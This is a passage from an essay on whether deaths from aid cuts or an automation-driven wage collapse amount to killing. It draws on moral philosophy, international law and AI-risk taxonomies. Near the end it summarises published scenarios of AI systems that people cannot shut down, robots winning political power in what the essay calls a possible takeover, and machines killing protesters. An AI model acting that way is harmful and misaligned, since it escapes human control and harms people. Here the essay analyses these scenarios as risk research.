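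A New York University professor named Brown called the historical estimate "patently absurd", in The College Fix's *NYU professor challenges patently absurd claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million*, because it credits USAID with more than the entire fall in worldwide mortality. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because HIV deaths would have kept rising without treatment, so aid can prevent more deaths than the total decline. The 92 million are also only 7% of all deaths in those countries over the period. A partial attempt to repeat the analysis, *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, posted on LessWrong, is more worrying. It used fewer control variables and found a much weaker result. The missing controls may explain the difference, but an estimate that depends heavily on them deserves caution.

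A second study, *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), covered cuts by all donors. It projected 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if current trends continue and 22.6 million if the cuts become severe. Lee Crawfurd of the Center for Global Development said people should treat the exact numbers cautiously but the general conclusion is probably right, according to CNN's *One year on from dismantling of USAID*.

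### Deaths so far

The Center for Global Development (2025) made its own estimate of deaths from American aid cuts by dividing the money cut by the cost of saving a life, which it put at $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian and food aid. Compared with 2024, health spending fell by $3.1 billion, which implies about 900,000 deaths. Humanitarian spending fell by $1.9 billion, which implies about 109,000 more. Using 2023 as the base year halves the total to about 510,000.

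Within months, the think tank concluded that deaths in the first year were probably much lower than it had forecast, except perhaps in places that depend on emergency relief. Much of the revision was due to HIV treatment. As many as 3.7 million people may have lost access to their drugs in early 2025, but by September the number on treatment was close to its earlier level. Officials had protected the drug supply by cutting staff and testing, which could lead to deaths later. South Africa's government paid for some of the lost services. Nigeria added $200 million to its health budget, but its American health aid fell by perhaps $500 million.

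Nobody has directly counted the deaths from the USAID cuts. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and Elon Musk, who led the effort to close the agency, have said that no deaths are linked to the cuts. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) tells the stories of three children whose parents say that the loss of American-funded medical care played a role in their deaths. The Center for Global Development also cites reports of more deaths from malnutrition in northern Nigeria, Somalia and the Rohingya refugee camps, and from malaria in northern Cameroon. Médecins Sans Frontières reported that 652 malnourished children died in its facilities in Katsina, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025.

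These reports make it very likely that the cuts have killed people, but they can't show whether the deaths number in the tens or hundreds of thousands. This is partly because the cuts also disrupted data collection. Center for Global Development's *We Don’t Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* calls for representative surveys in the places that need relief most. Deaths after a collapse in wages could be just as hard to count, since most would happen in the same places.

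### If donors were ten times richer

The cuts show that rich countries may stop helping people abroad even when the help costs them very little. James Macinko, who worked on the *Lancet* study, estimated that the average American taxpayer contributed about 18 cents a day to USAID, according to Michigan Public's *Study* (2025). But donors still gave $174 billion, and political pressure in the United States restored some of the programmes that most obviously kept people alive.

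Most people who lost aid still had some other income, and researchers expect many of the deaths to come from untreated disease. If wages collapsed, foreign money might have to cover a person's entire budget, and governments like South Africa's would have less revenue to make up any shortfall.

On the other hand, donors would have far more to give. If their incomes rose tenfold and they still gave 0.26% of income, aid would total about $1.7 trillion a year. Split equally among the nearly four billion people in low- and lower-middle-income countries, that would be around $1.20 a day each, which buys roughly what $3 or more would buy in the United States. Giving the same share of income as today could then keep almost everyone in those countries alive, if donors sent all of it as cash and food did not become more expensive.

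However, donor countries have given a smaller share of their income as they have grown much richer, from about 0.5% in 1960 to about half that in 2025. The total they gave still grew several times over because their economies grew.

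## Is it killing, letting die, or no injustice at all?

Most moral theories imply that it is wrong to leave people to starve in an economy rich enough to feed them. They differ on whether doing so amounts to killing, who is responsible, and whether anyone may force the rich to help. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick came closest to denying that such deaths are unjust. But even his theory limits ownership in a way that could entitle landless people to compensation if the owners of machines held all the land.

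In an invented case, a woman owns a 200-hectare farm whose wages feed 100 people, the workers and their families. She replaces the crops with solar panels and computers, and dismisses the workers with their final pay, breaking no contract. Her yearly profit rises from $50,000 to $1 million. The workers own no land, no other employer needs them, and the government does nothing, so they starve. Supporting all 100 people at $3 a day each would have cost her about $110,000 a year, or 11% of her new profit.

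### Is letting people starve as bad as killing them?

Many people would judge the owner less harshly if she only let her workers die than if she killed them, for example by poisoning them. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), the philosopher James Rachels questioned whether this difference matters in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith. Rachels concluded that when killing is worse than letting die, it is worse for some other reason, such as a crueller motive.

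The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several replies. Frances Kamm denies that the two men are morally equal. She thinks that if killing one of them could bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Warren Quinn accepts that a wicked killing and a wicked letting die may be equally bad, but holds that killing needs a much stronger justification. Similarly, police need less reason than ordinary citizens to enter someone's home, yet an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a citizen's. By Quinn's reasoning, the farm owner could refuse to feed the workers if helping would ruin her, but she could not shoot them to avoid ruin. Helping would cost her only 11% of her profit, though, which is a poor excuse for refusing if she has any duty to help.

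Rachels extended his argument to famine in *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979). He says that someone who sits reading beside a starving child and doesn't hand her a spare sandwich is a moral monster. He argues that ignoring a starving child is no more acceptable when she is far away, though it is easier. If twenty people could feed her and all watch her die, each is fully guilty. His general argument is that killing is wrong mainly because the victim loses his life, and someone left to die loses his life too.

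Philippa Foot had already pointed out that people see a great difference between letting foreigners starve and sending them poisoned food. The philosopher Richard Trammell gave a more precise example. It would be very wrong to shoot a stranger because somebody threatened to steal $1,000 from you if you didn't, but refusing to pay $1,000 to save a stranger's life seems less wrong. Rachels answers that both choices end with the stranger dead and the $1,000 in your pocket. That is true, but it assumes that only the outcome matters, which his opponents deny.

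Rachels also suspects that the distinction appeals to people in rich countries because it suits them. They lose little by never killing anyone, would lose a lot by having to feed the hungry, and are in no danger of starving. The owners of machines would have the same reasons to find the distinction convincing, though these reasons don't show that it is false.

### How much must the owners give?

Peter Singer's argument works even if killing is worse than letting die. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written when refugees from Bangladesh's war of independence were going hungry, he argued that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. For example, a man who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond must pull her out, even if his clothes get muddy. Singer thinks it makes no difference how far away the child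 is or how many other people could help. By this argument, the farm owner must feed her former workers, and so must any stranger with money to spare.

Many critics find this too demanding. If someone gives away the five dollars he was going to spend on a record, he faces the same choice about his next five dollars. Trammell wrote that such an ethic might discourage even "a philosophical John the Baptist". Rachels accepts this consequence because he believes people are wrong to buy luxuries while others starve. John Arthur replied that people are also entitled to keep some of what is theirs.

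Full automation would greatly weaken this objection if owners shared the cost, because they would hardly notice losing the 0.5% of output calculated earlier. But if the only willing donors received 1% of world output between them, they would have to give up half their income, which could be a heavy burden even in a very rich world.

### Did the farm owner do harm or allow it?

The owner dug up the crops and ended the jobs, so she did more than stand by. Philosophers discuss similar puzzles as "safety net" cases. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man jumps from a burning building and his enemy pulls away the net that a firefighter has put there. The enemy clearly kills him. In another, a man learns that his accountant is about to donate a tenth of the man's income to save people in a distant village, and he phones to stop the payment. He also acts, but he seems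 only to let the villagers die.

Jeff McMahan's explanation is that the man was withdrawing his own help, while the enemy removed someone else's. On his view, withdrawing protection counts as letting die only if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and if the protection either still needed that person's support or had not yet begun to work. The farm owner provided the jobs, and they depended on her land and money every day, so McMahan's test implies that she let the workers die. Quinn and Jonathan Bennett would say that she did harm, because the deaths resulted from something she did. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put such cases in a separate category, enabling harm. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it.

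The answer could change if the workers had a right to the field. In Fiona Woollard's account, removing a barrier against harm can count as doing harm if the barrier belonged to the victim. So a company that ploughs up land a village has farmed for generations may be killing the villagers, even if the company legally owns the land.

The workers might also argue that if the owner had never existed, they could have farmed the land themselves. An example from Shelly Kagan suggests this isn't enough to make her a killer. A king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat, but the king still only let him die. Whether the farm owner killed anyone therefore depends largely on who was entitled to the land, a question that the distinction between doing and allowing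 cannot settle.

### Can a whole society commit murder?

In *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels accused society of killing workers through hunger, overcrowding and filthy water. He called this "social murder", a phrase he took from the workers' newspapers. He reasoned that an attacker who kills someone commits manslaughter, or murder if the attacker knew the injury would be fatal. He argued that society likewise commits murder when it puts thousands of people where they are bound to die early, uses the law to keep them there, knows the result and lets it continue. He conceded that the offence was "more one of omission than of commission", and quoted official reports to try to prove that society knew what was happening.

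In another passage, which Tribune magazine reprinted as *Friedrich Engels on Social Murder* (2021), Engels wrote that far more people died of illnesses caused by long hunger than of starvation itself. The same was often true in later famines.

In a footnote, Engels explains that by "society" he means the class in power. He says this class has a duty to see that nobody starves, a claim he would have to prove to English capitalists but not to his German readers. His charge of murder depends on that duty, since merely knowing that strangers will die of hunger this year, as most people do, doesn't make someone a murderer. In the farm case he would blame the owners as a class and the government that keeps hungry people off the owners' land.

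Galtung (1969), in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, defined violence as whatever keeps people's actual condition below what is possible with existing knowledge and resources, even if nobody knows or intends the result. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis today is violence because medicine could have prevented it, while one in the eighteenth century probably was not. Galtung calls violence with no identifiable attacker structural, and his examples include preventable starvation. The farm workers' deaths count as violence whatever the owner intended, because she, the government or a charity could have fed them.

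Galtung worried that a morality aimed only at intended harm would catch "the small fry" and miss the largest causes of death. But under his definition, violence can increase because more becomes possible, even if nobody's life gets worse. Suppose AI made it possible for everyone to live to 120, but only half the population received the treatment. The other half would suffer more violence, though they lived exactly as long as they would have otherwise. That might well be unjust, but it seems strange to call it violence.

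Critics think such definitions are too broad. C. A. J. Coady argued in 1986 that a wide definition of violence encourages people to believe they face one problem with one solution. A siege ends when the army leaves, but the farm workers would still be hungry if the owner left. Galtung partly answers this by distinguishing structural from personal violence and sometimes calling the structural kind "social injustice" to avoid overusing the word "violence".

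"Murder" is harder to defend. Most people think you may kill a murderer if that is the only way to save your own life. If the farm owner were literally a murderer, the workers would be allowed to shoot her when that was their only way to get food. They might also be allowed to shoot any other rich person who had knowingly refused to help. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs a different word for what the owner did, even if it was very wrong.

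### Do the rules harm the poor?

In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Thomas Pogge tried to show, without calling poverty murder, that rich people harm the poor. He started from the negative duty not to harm others, which even libertarians accept and which most people consider stronger than the positive duty to help them. Rich countries' governments, acting for their citizens, shape and enforce the rules of world trade, debt and property. If these rules foreseeably cause severe poverty, and workable alternatives would avoid most of it, imposing the rules harms the poor. For example, the rules usually let whoever seizes power in a country sell its oil and borrow in its name, which makes coups more attractive and leaves the population with the debts.

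Reitberger (2008) objects in *Poverty, negative duties and the global institutional order* that Pogge doesn't separate the harm done by global rules from the harm done by individual countries' own policies. The thesis *World poverty, human rights, and global justice* examines the further criticism that Pogge defines negative duties too broadly and blurs the line between institutions that do harm and those that allow it. Keeping a bad rule when a better one is available does look rather like failing to help.

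Pogge's argument could fit an automated economy better than today's. Researchers now disagree about how much poverty results from global rules and how much from bad government at home. If machines were cheaper than any worker, no government could end poverty just by creating jobs, so the rules about who owns machines and land, and who pays tax on them, would matter more. A cheap transfer to everyone would be an obvious alternative to rules that left landless people without an income, so much of the responsibility for the farm workers' deaths would lie with the legislators and voters who chose those rules. If the farm were in a poor country and its computers served customers in a rich one, citizens of the rich country might share the blame.

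A claim of harm always compares what happened with an alternative. Pogge compares people's lives with what they would be under fairer rules. Libertarians reject that comparison because they don't think anyone has a right to those rules.

### Nozick's case for the owner

Nozick (1974) argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a distribution of property is just if it came about in a just way, however unequal it is. His three principles cover how people may acquire unowned things, how they may transfer them by sale or gift, and how to correct past injustice. The Marxist philosopher Cohen (1985) wrote in *Nozick on Appropriation* that libertarianism rests on the claim that each person owns himself and his abilities. Under full automation, the farm workers would still own their abilities but could not earn enough from them to live on.

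If the owner bought her farm fairly, she violates nobody's rights under this theory by dismissing the workers, even if they starve. Nozick held that a right to life is not a right to whatever one needs to live, because those things may belong to other people. In his view, taxing her to feed the workers would violate her rights. He could still think she had behaved badly, because he denied that all obligations are enforceable (Vallentyne, 2011, *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*). The owner might therefore have a duty to help even though nobody could rightfully make her do so.

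Her position would be much weaker if someone had once stolen the land. According to Milburn's *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso*, David Lyons suggested in 1981 that Nozick's followers should support returning much of the United States to Native Americans. The Irish evictions discussed earlier raise the same problem, since many of the landlords' titles came from confiscations. But correcting old thefts would do nothing for hungry people whose ancestors never owned any land.

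### If machine owners held all the land

John Locke thought that people could come to own natural things by working on them, provided that they left "enough and as good" for others. Nozick adopted a weaker version of this condition, known as the Lockean proviso. Under it, a person may not take permanent ownership of something if losing the use of it leaves others worse off, unless she compensates them. The proviso also restricts what later owners may do. Someone who owns the only water hole left in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if the others dried up through no fault of his own. The owner of an island may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea.

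Many losses don't count under Nozick's proviso. A firm that builds robots and undercuts human workers owes them nothing, because Nozick excludes harm from competition. He also defends a researcher who invents a drug, makes it from plentiful chemicals and refuses to sell it except on her own terms, because sick people are no worse off than if she had never made it. The owner of an AI system is much like the researcher, while people who own all the land are more like the owner of the water hole. A single farm owner does nothing wrong under the proviso if the workers can use good land elsewhere. But if machine owners together held all the usable land, the proviso could apply even if each had bought a share independently.

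Nozick believed that free markets would hardly ever violate the proviso. He argued that private property makes an economy so productive that even people who own nothing gain, partly because they have more employers to choose from. Full automation would take away that choice of employers. The early socialist Charles Fourier had claimed that civilisation owed everyone a guaranteed minimum income because it had taken away their freedom to gather, graze and hunt. Nozick replied that it owed this only to people, if any, who had lost more from civilisation than they had gained. Landless people whose work was worth nothing could well be among them.

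How much they can claim depends on what we compare their lives with. One option is a world in which the particular owner never took the land, but Milburn argues that Nozick meant a world with no private property at all. Otherwise, someone who claimed a forest and sold timber would have to compensate existing timber firms for the fall in prices. Owners owe less on Milburn's reading, but they must still consider each person separately, so a large gain for everyone else doesn't make up for one woman who starves.

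The invented economy used earlier shows how much the comparison matters. With 9,900 machines, the wage is 0.005 units, and a person needs 0.02 to stay alive. Suppose nobody owned the land and the 100 workers shared what they could grow on it without machines. If the land were as productive as before the machines came, they would grow 10 units, or 0.1 each. But people take better care of land they own, so common land might produce much less.

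| Productivity of unowned land, compared with owned land | A worker's income without private property | What the owners must add to her wage | Can she live on the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.1 | 0.095 | Yes |
| A quarter | 0.025 | 0.02 | Just |
| A tenth | 0.01 | 0.005 | No |

In the first row, compensating all 100 workers takes 9.5% of output, far more than keeping them alive would. In the last row, the owners could pay everything the proviso requires and still let the workers starve, because unowned land would have supported only 25 of them.

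The last row may be the most realistic for the world as a whole. Before farming, the Earth supported perhaps ten million people. An owner could therefore argue that without private property most of today's workers would have starved or never been born. Milburn answers the second problem by comparing each worker with a similar person who exists in the world without property. That person would at least be alive. But if most people couldn't survive in that world, it is hard to justify comparing every worker with someone who did.

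It also matters whether we compare whole lives. If we do, a 60-year-old who earned good wages for decades before they collapsed may have had a better life than almost any hunter-gatherer, even if she now starves. Owners would owe her nothing, though they might owe a hungry child a great deal. Milburn doesn't go that far. He discusses someone from Kiribati, a country of low Pacific islands, who has benefited from the modern economy and whose home is sinking because of climate change. He argues that she would have a claim if others left her to drown, but probably only to rescue and a place in another economy.

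*You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* interprets the proviso so strictly that nobody has ever validly acquired any natural resources. In that case, the farm owner never had a right to keep the workers off the land. But nobody else would validly own land either, including small farmers who live on what they grow.

### If the facts of the farm case were different

Small changes to the story would alter some of these judgments and leave others as they were.

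| Change to the case | Effect |
|---|---|
| There is good unowned land nearby | The proviso no longer protects the workers. Singer would still expect people to feed them until their first harvest. |
| The owner's grandfather stole the farm from the workers' families | Nozick's principle of correcting past injustice now supports the workers, and by Woollard's account the owner may have done harm. |
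| Nobody could have known that the workers would find no other jobs | Engels and Pogge lose much of their case, because both rely on foreseeable deaths. Galtung would still call the deaths violence if people could have prevented them. |
| A drought leaves nobody with food to spare | Singer and Rachels would blame nobody, and Galtung would see no violence. |
| A charity supports the workers well enough to compensate them | By Milburn's reasoning, the owner's title satisfies the proviso even though she paid nothing. |

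### Is it worse not to be exploited?

The economist Joan Robinson remarked in *Economic Philosophy* (1962) that the misery of being exploited by capitalists is nothing compared to the misery of not being exploited at all. She was thinking of poor countries where many people could not find enough work. Her remark is awkward for theories that explain the injustice of capitalism by what employers take from their workers.

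Karl Marx measured exploitation by comparing how long people work with how much labour it takes to produce what their wages buy:

rate of exploitation = (hours worked − hours needed to produce what the wage buys) ÷ hours needed to produce what the wage buys

Suppose a farm worker works ten hours a day, and her daily wage buys goods that take six hours of labour to produce. The other four hours are unpaid, so her rate of exploitation is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. If the owner dismisses her, she does no unpaid work and is no longer exploited, even though she has no wage and starts to go hungry.

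Marx called the unemployed a reserve army, because competition from people desperate for work helps employers keep wages down. This makes the unemployed useful to capitalists even when nobody hires them. The explanation fails under full automation, because owners would not need workers or have any reason to care about their wages. Wright's idea of nonexploitative oppression covers people whom the powerful want off the land, but not people they merely ignore.

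John Roemer (1982) defined exploitation in a way that doesn't require anyone to work for anyone else. Roughly, a group is exploited if it would be better off leaving the economy with an equal share of society's property, and the people it left behind would be worse off. The farm workers would probably count as exploited, since an equal share of the land and machines would feed them and the owner would lose by giving it up. But "exploited" then means little more than having less than a fair share, and Nozick would reply that the workers were never entitled to an equal one.

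## Where do law and AI-risk taxonomies place deaths that nobody intends?

A government that foresaw mass starvation and did nothing would probably commit no international crime, though it would usually violate the right to food if it had accepted the main treaty on that right. International criminal law and two prominent taxonomies of AI risk classify mass deaths largely by what people intended, so deaths that somebody foresees but nobody wants are hard to classify under any of them. Researchers have published probabilities for a collapse in wages and for human extinction, but none of the taxonomies and surveys discussed here gives one for mass death from economic exclusion.

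### Starvation as genocide

Article II of the United Nations' 1948 Genocide Convention lists five acts that can amount to genocide. Paragraph (c) covers deliberately inflicting on a group "conditions of life calculated to bring about its physical destruction", wholly or in part. The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, a guide to what prosecutors must prove, gives examples of such conditions, including depriving people of food or medical care and systematically expelling them from their homes.

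Starving people is genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". Neither the poor nor people whose work has lost its value are such a group. A government that let them die to save money would not be committing genocide, even if most of the dead happened to belong to one minority.

The Irish were a national group, so whether British policy in the 1840s meets this definition depends mainly on intent. If the government wanted to reform Irish society, as Charles Trevelyan did, rather than destroy the Irish, its policy was not genocide in the legal sense, however many deaths it foresaw.

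### Extermination and the need for an attack

Any civilians can be victims of extermination, a crime against humanity, in peace or war. Under Article 7 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, extermination includes intentionally imposing living conditions, such as "the deprivation of access to food and medicine", that are calculated to destroy part of a population.

The mental element is broader than for genocide. Under Article 30, a person intends a result if he means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". A minister who was certain that people would die could therefore intend their deaths in the legal sense without wanting them, but knowing only that they might die would not be enough.

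Suppose a finance minister learns that a million people will starve next year because their wages have collapsed. The treasury could easily feed them, but he does nothing. His knowledge might satisfy Article 30. But extermination must also be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows from the policy of a state or organisation. The attack need not be military, but the state or organisation must "actively promote or encourage" it.

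A footnote in the *Elements of Crimes* allows a government's deliberate failure to act to count as carrying out a policy of attack, but only in exceptional circumstances and only if the failure is consciously aimed at encouraging the attack. Judges cannot infer the policy from inaction alone, so a prosecutor would have to prove more than that a minister knew and did nothing.

The word "calculated" could cause further difficulty because it might mean that somebody designed the conditions to kill people, or only that the conditions were likely to kill them. Under Article 22, judges must interpret an ambiguous definition in favour of the accused.

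The case would be stronger if the government had turned away charities or driven hungry families off land they were farming. In 2014 a UN commission of inquiry found that North Korean officials had committed crimes against humanity during the famine of the 1990s. They had obstructed food aid and restricted people's movement, knowing this would worsen the starvation. The commission reached this conclusion even though the officials' purpose was to preserve the political system, not to kill. But the commission was not a court, and no international court has tried the officials.

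Leaders have also been convicted partly for what they failed to do. In 1998 the UN tribunal for Rwanda sentenced Jean Kambanda, prime minister during the genocide, for crimes that included failing to stop massacres. But other people were carrying out those massacres, whereas people could die after a collapse in wages without anyone attacking them.

Starvation was long absent from international courts, as Kulamadayil (2024) observes in *Global Starvation Governance and International Law*, but the war in Gaza has now brought it before them. In November 2024, ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, who both reject the accusations. The judges found reasonable grounds to suspect them of murder and of using starvation as a method of warfare, but did not find that the evidence covered every element of extermination.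 The war crime of starvation requires an armed conflict, so prosecutors could not use it against a government that neglected its people in peacetime.

The ICC can try only human beings, not companies or AI systems. Neither the United States nor China, which have most of the world's AI hardware, is a member.

### Marcus's four degrees

In *Famine Crimes in International Law*, Marcus (2003) argued that governments too often escape blame for famines by attributing them to bad weather. He divided their conduct into four degrees and proposed that international law explicitly criminalize two of them.

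| Degree | What the government does | Crime? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Deliberately uses hunger to exterminate people | Yes |
| Second | Recklessly continues policies after learning that they cause mass starvation | Yes |
| Third | Ignores mass hunger out of indifference, although it may have the means to respond | No |
| Fourth | Fails to respond effectively because it is incompetent or hopelessly corrupt | No |

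His main examples are Soviet Ukraine in the 1930s, Ethiopia in the 1980s and North Korea in the 1990s. Ethiopia's foreign minister told an American diplomat that food was "a major element in our strategy against the secessionists". All three governments actively contributed to the famines. Soviet officials, for instance, kept exporting grain while Ukrainians starved.

The finance minister who does nothing falls into the third degree, so Marcus would not prosecute him. He might fall into the second if he had abolished unemployment benefit to save money, learned that people were dying as a result and refused to restore it. A minister whose country had never had such a benefit would stay in the third degree, although people there would be just as hungry.

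Marcus argues that existing law already covers the first two degrees, but his argument for the second is weaker. He concedes that recklessness is not enough to make someone directly responsible for genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. He relies instead on the rule that leaders can be guilty if they recklessly fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. That rule would be of little use after a collapse in wages, because an official who correctly rejects a claim for a benefit that no longer exists has not committed a crime that his minister could have prevented.

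He also relies on a ruling by the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that widespread crimes can themselves show that a policy exists, even if no one formally adopted it. This would be harder to argue at the ICC because of its rule about inaction.

Deaths that accumulate slowly would be difficult to prosecute even under Marcus's proposal. He distinguishes famine, which causes widespread death, from chronic malnutrition like India's. If wages fell gradually and death rates rose a little each year, prosecutors might struggle to show that a famine had taken place.

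Political scientists took up Marcus's proposal more than lawyers did, according to *Social theory of genocidal starvation* (2025), a World Peace Foundation paper. The international lawyer Tom Dannenbaum sees potential value in a specific crime of famine, but he cautions in *Tom Dannenbaum on international criminal law and starvation* that criminal trials may not be a useful response to famine atrocities.

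### The right to food

Human rights law covers neglect much better. More than 170 countries have joined the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Article 11 recognises everyone's right to adequate food and to be free from hunger. In 1999 the UN committee that monitors the treaty said that these rights give member countries three duties.

The duty to respect means a government must not take away people's existing access to food, for example by seizing the field that feeds a family. The duty to protect means it must stop companies and other private parties from doing so. The duty to fulfil means it must help people feed themselves and provide food directly to those who cannot get it for reasons beyond their control. Someone whose labour is worth less than the food she needs, and who has no other income or land, is clearly in that position. The finance minister's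 government would be violating her right whether or not anyone wanted her to die.

Article 2 gives governments some room for excuses because it requires each of them to realise the right "progressively", using as much of its available resources as it can. Marcus points out that states have repeatedly insisted on this kind of wording because they do not accept an absolute obligation. Critics also object that the right is vague, that it demands action instead of restraint and that courts cannot properly enforce it.

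The committee distinguishes governments that are unable to feed people from those that are unwilling. A government that says it is unable must show that it has made every effort to do so, including asking for foreign help. After a tenfold rise in output, few rich countries could plausibly claim to be unable to spend 0.5% of that output on keeping people alive. Burundi might still be unable to pay, since it has little AI to tax. The covenant calls for international assistance, but rich countries have not accepted that this legally obliges them to give any particular amount.

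Enforcement is weak. The committee can criticise a government but cannot compel it to pay. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so Article 11 does not bind it. National courts can do more, as India's Supreme Court did when it ordered states to carry out their food programmes. In an article for New York University's journal of international law, Kearney suggests prosecuting individual leaders for grave violations of the right to food. Prosecutors would still have to prove every element of an international crime.

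The table applies these rules to five governments whose people are starving because their labour has lost its value. Each government is assumed to have ratified the covenant.

| What the government does | International crime | Marcus's degree | Does it violate the right to food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds food from an ethnic group in order to destroy it | Genocide, and probably extermination | First | Yes |
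| Blocks food supplies in order to kill unemployed people of every ethnicity | Probably extermination | First | Yes |
| Abolishes benefits to save money and continues after learning that people are dying | Hard to prove | Second | Yes |
| Foresees the deaths, could prevent them and does nothing | Probably none | Third | Yes |
| Tries everything, including asking for aid, but cannot afford enough food | None | Fourth at most | No |

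### Critch and Russell's six types

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for the technology and what they expected it to do. They borrow the method from safety engineering, where a tree of yes-or-no questions helps to ensure that no kind of failure is overlooked. Their tree has six end points:

1. Diffusion of responsibility: no unified group is accountable for creating the AI.
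2. "Bigger than expected": its creators did not expect it to have a major effect on society.
3. "Worse than expected": they expected a major effect but not a substantial risk.
4. Willful indifference: they expected harm but did not intend it.
5. Criminal weaponization: creators outside government intended harm.
6. State weaponization: creators acting for a government intended harm.

Death from economic exclusion could belong to any of the first four types. If thousands of firms each built a few of the machines that replaced workers, responsibility would be diffuse. If one dominant company built them and expected wages to rise, the result would be worse than expected. If it knew that wages would collapse and went ahead because the business was profitable, that would be willful indifference. Workers would die in each case, but the type matters for prevention because a warning might change the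 plans of a company that had made a mistake, while an indifferent one would probably need regulation.

However, the tree classifies harm only by the conduct of the AI's creators. It has no place for a finance minister who built no machines but refuses to feed the people they replaced. Critch and Russell want their taxonomy to help people find useful interventions, but for this risk it overlooks transfer payments, an obvious option that could keep people alive regardless of who built the machines or what the builders expected.

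Their main story about diffuse responsibility, "The Production Web", begins with software that automates managers' jobs. Companies that keep human workers fall behind, and fully automated firms increasingly trade with each other. Most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, sometimes enough to retire on, and average living standards rise at first. Later the firms use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. People depend on the firms for basic needs, so they cannot easily shut them down. A shutdown might cause a famine, but waiting too long could lead to extinction.

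The threat in this story is the loss of oxygen, which would endanger rich people too. A basic income would not replace the oxygen. The story is therefore an extreme version of machines competing with people for resources, rather than a case of people starving because they are poor.

### Is "unintentional omnicide" unintentional?

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) consider only "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. They first separate cases that involve an intent to kill from those that don't, then divide the intentional cases by whether the intent belongs to states, institutions, individuals or AI systems.

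Their story of "unintentional omnicide" comes much closer to death from economic exclusion. Humanoid robots become common in 2027, and people befriend them and argue that they deserve rights. By 2030 robots are legal persons in many places and do almost all valuable work. Some countries treat owning an intelligent robot as slavery and ban it, so very few people can live on income from machines. Robots also outnumber human voters, and AI systems hold political office. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, and machines kill the violent protesters "as pests". Most other people starve within a few years of the world giving up farming.

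All four steps from automation to starvation occur in this story: people lose their wages, they lose their income from property, nobody with power helps them, and they have no land on which to grow food. The story also describes an AI takeover if winning power through elections counts as seizing it.

The label "unintentional" doesn't fit every death, because machines kill the protesters on purpose. In a similar situation, Critch and Tsimerman count the whole omnicide as intentional if an intentional killing leads to the deaths of almost everyone, a rule they compare to the legal doctrine of transferred intent. In their story, though, most people die because farming has ended, not because of the attack on the protesters. The rule would apply more clearly if the protesters would otherwise have brought the farms back.

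The starvation is also foreseen. Critch and Tsimerman write that many of those involved accept the deaths as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress. Critch and Tsimerman use "unintentional" to mean that nobody has the goal of killing humans. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, however, people could still count as intending the deaths if they knew that the deaths would follow in the ordinary course of events. "Unwanted" would describe the starvation more accurately, but it would not fit the killing of the protesters. The ICC could not try the robots for either, even if national law treated them as persons, because it has jurisdiction only over human beings.

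A more important limitation is that the taxonomy covers only omnicide, which has to kill nearly everyone. If a collapse in wages killed all 811 million people now below the World Bank's poverty line, their deaths would fall outside the taxonomy because nine-tenths of humanity would still be alive.

### Other taxonomies and assessments

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie place wages below subsistence under mass unemployment, among the "systemic" risks that no single actor intends. They describe how people without economic power could lose political influence, but not how they could starve. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and recovery is possible, so mass death from economic exclusion could meet their definition without threatening humanity's survival. Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, which also has no single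 culprit but is mainly about losing influence.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 1,600 risks taken from other publications, records whether each risk is intentional and whether humans or AI cause it, though many entries do not fit neatly into one category. The heading closest to economic exclusion covers greater inequality and worse jobs, and readers would have to infer starvation from that.

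The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It lists labour-market effects among the systemic risks, next to threats to human autonomy, and its summary describes the effects on workers in terms of jobs and wages. It discusses future capabilities up to 2030, a reasonable horizon for most policymaking, but the wage collapses in economic models could come later.

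### Has anyone estimated the probability?

Matthew Barnett guesses in his Epoch AI article that there is a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years. This is the most relevant number for economic exclusion, but it covers only wages, so it can't serve as an estimate of the chance that people die because AI leaves them unable to earn a living.

Surveys of AI researchers concentrate on other outcomes. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the wording, that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The survey team also asked how concerning it would be if nearly full automation left most people economically powerless, but not how likely this was or whether anyone would die.

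The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament came closer, because it also covered disasters short of extinction. The table gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

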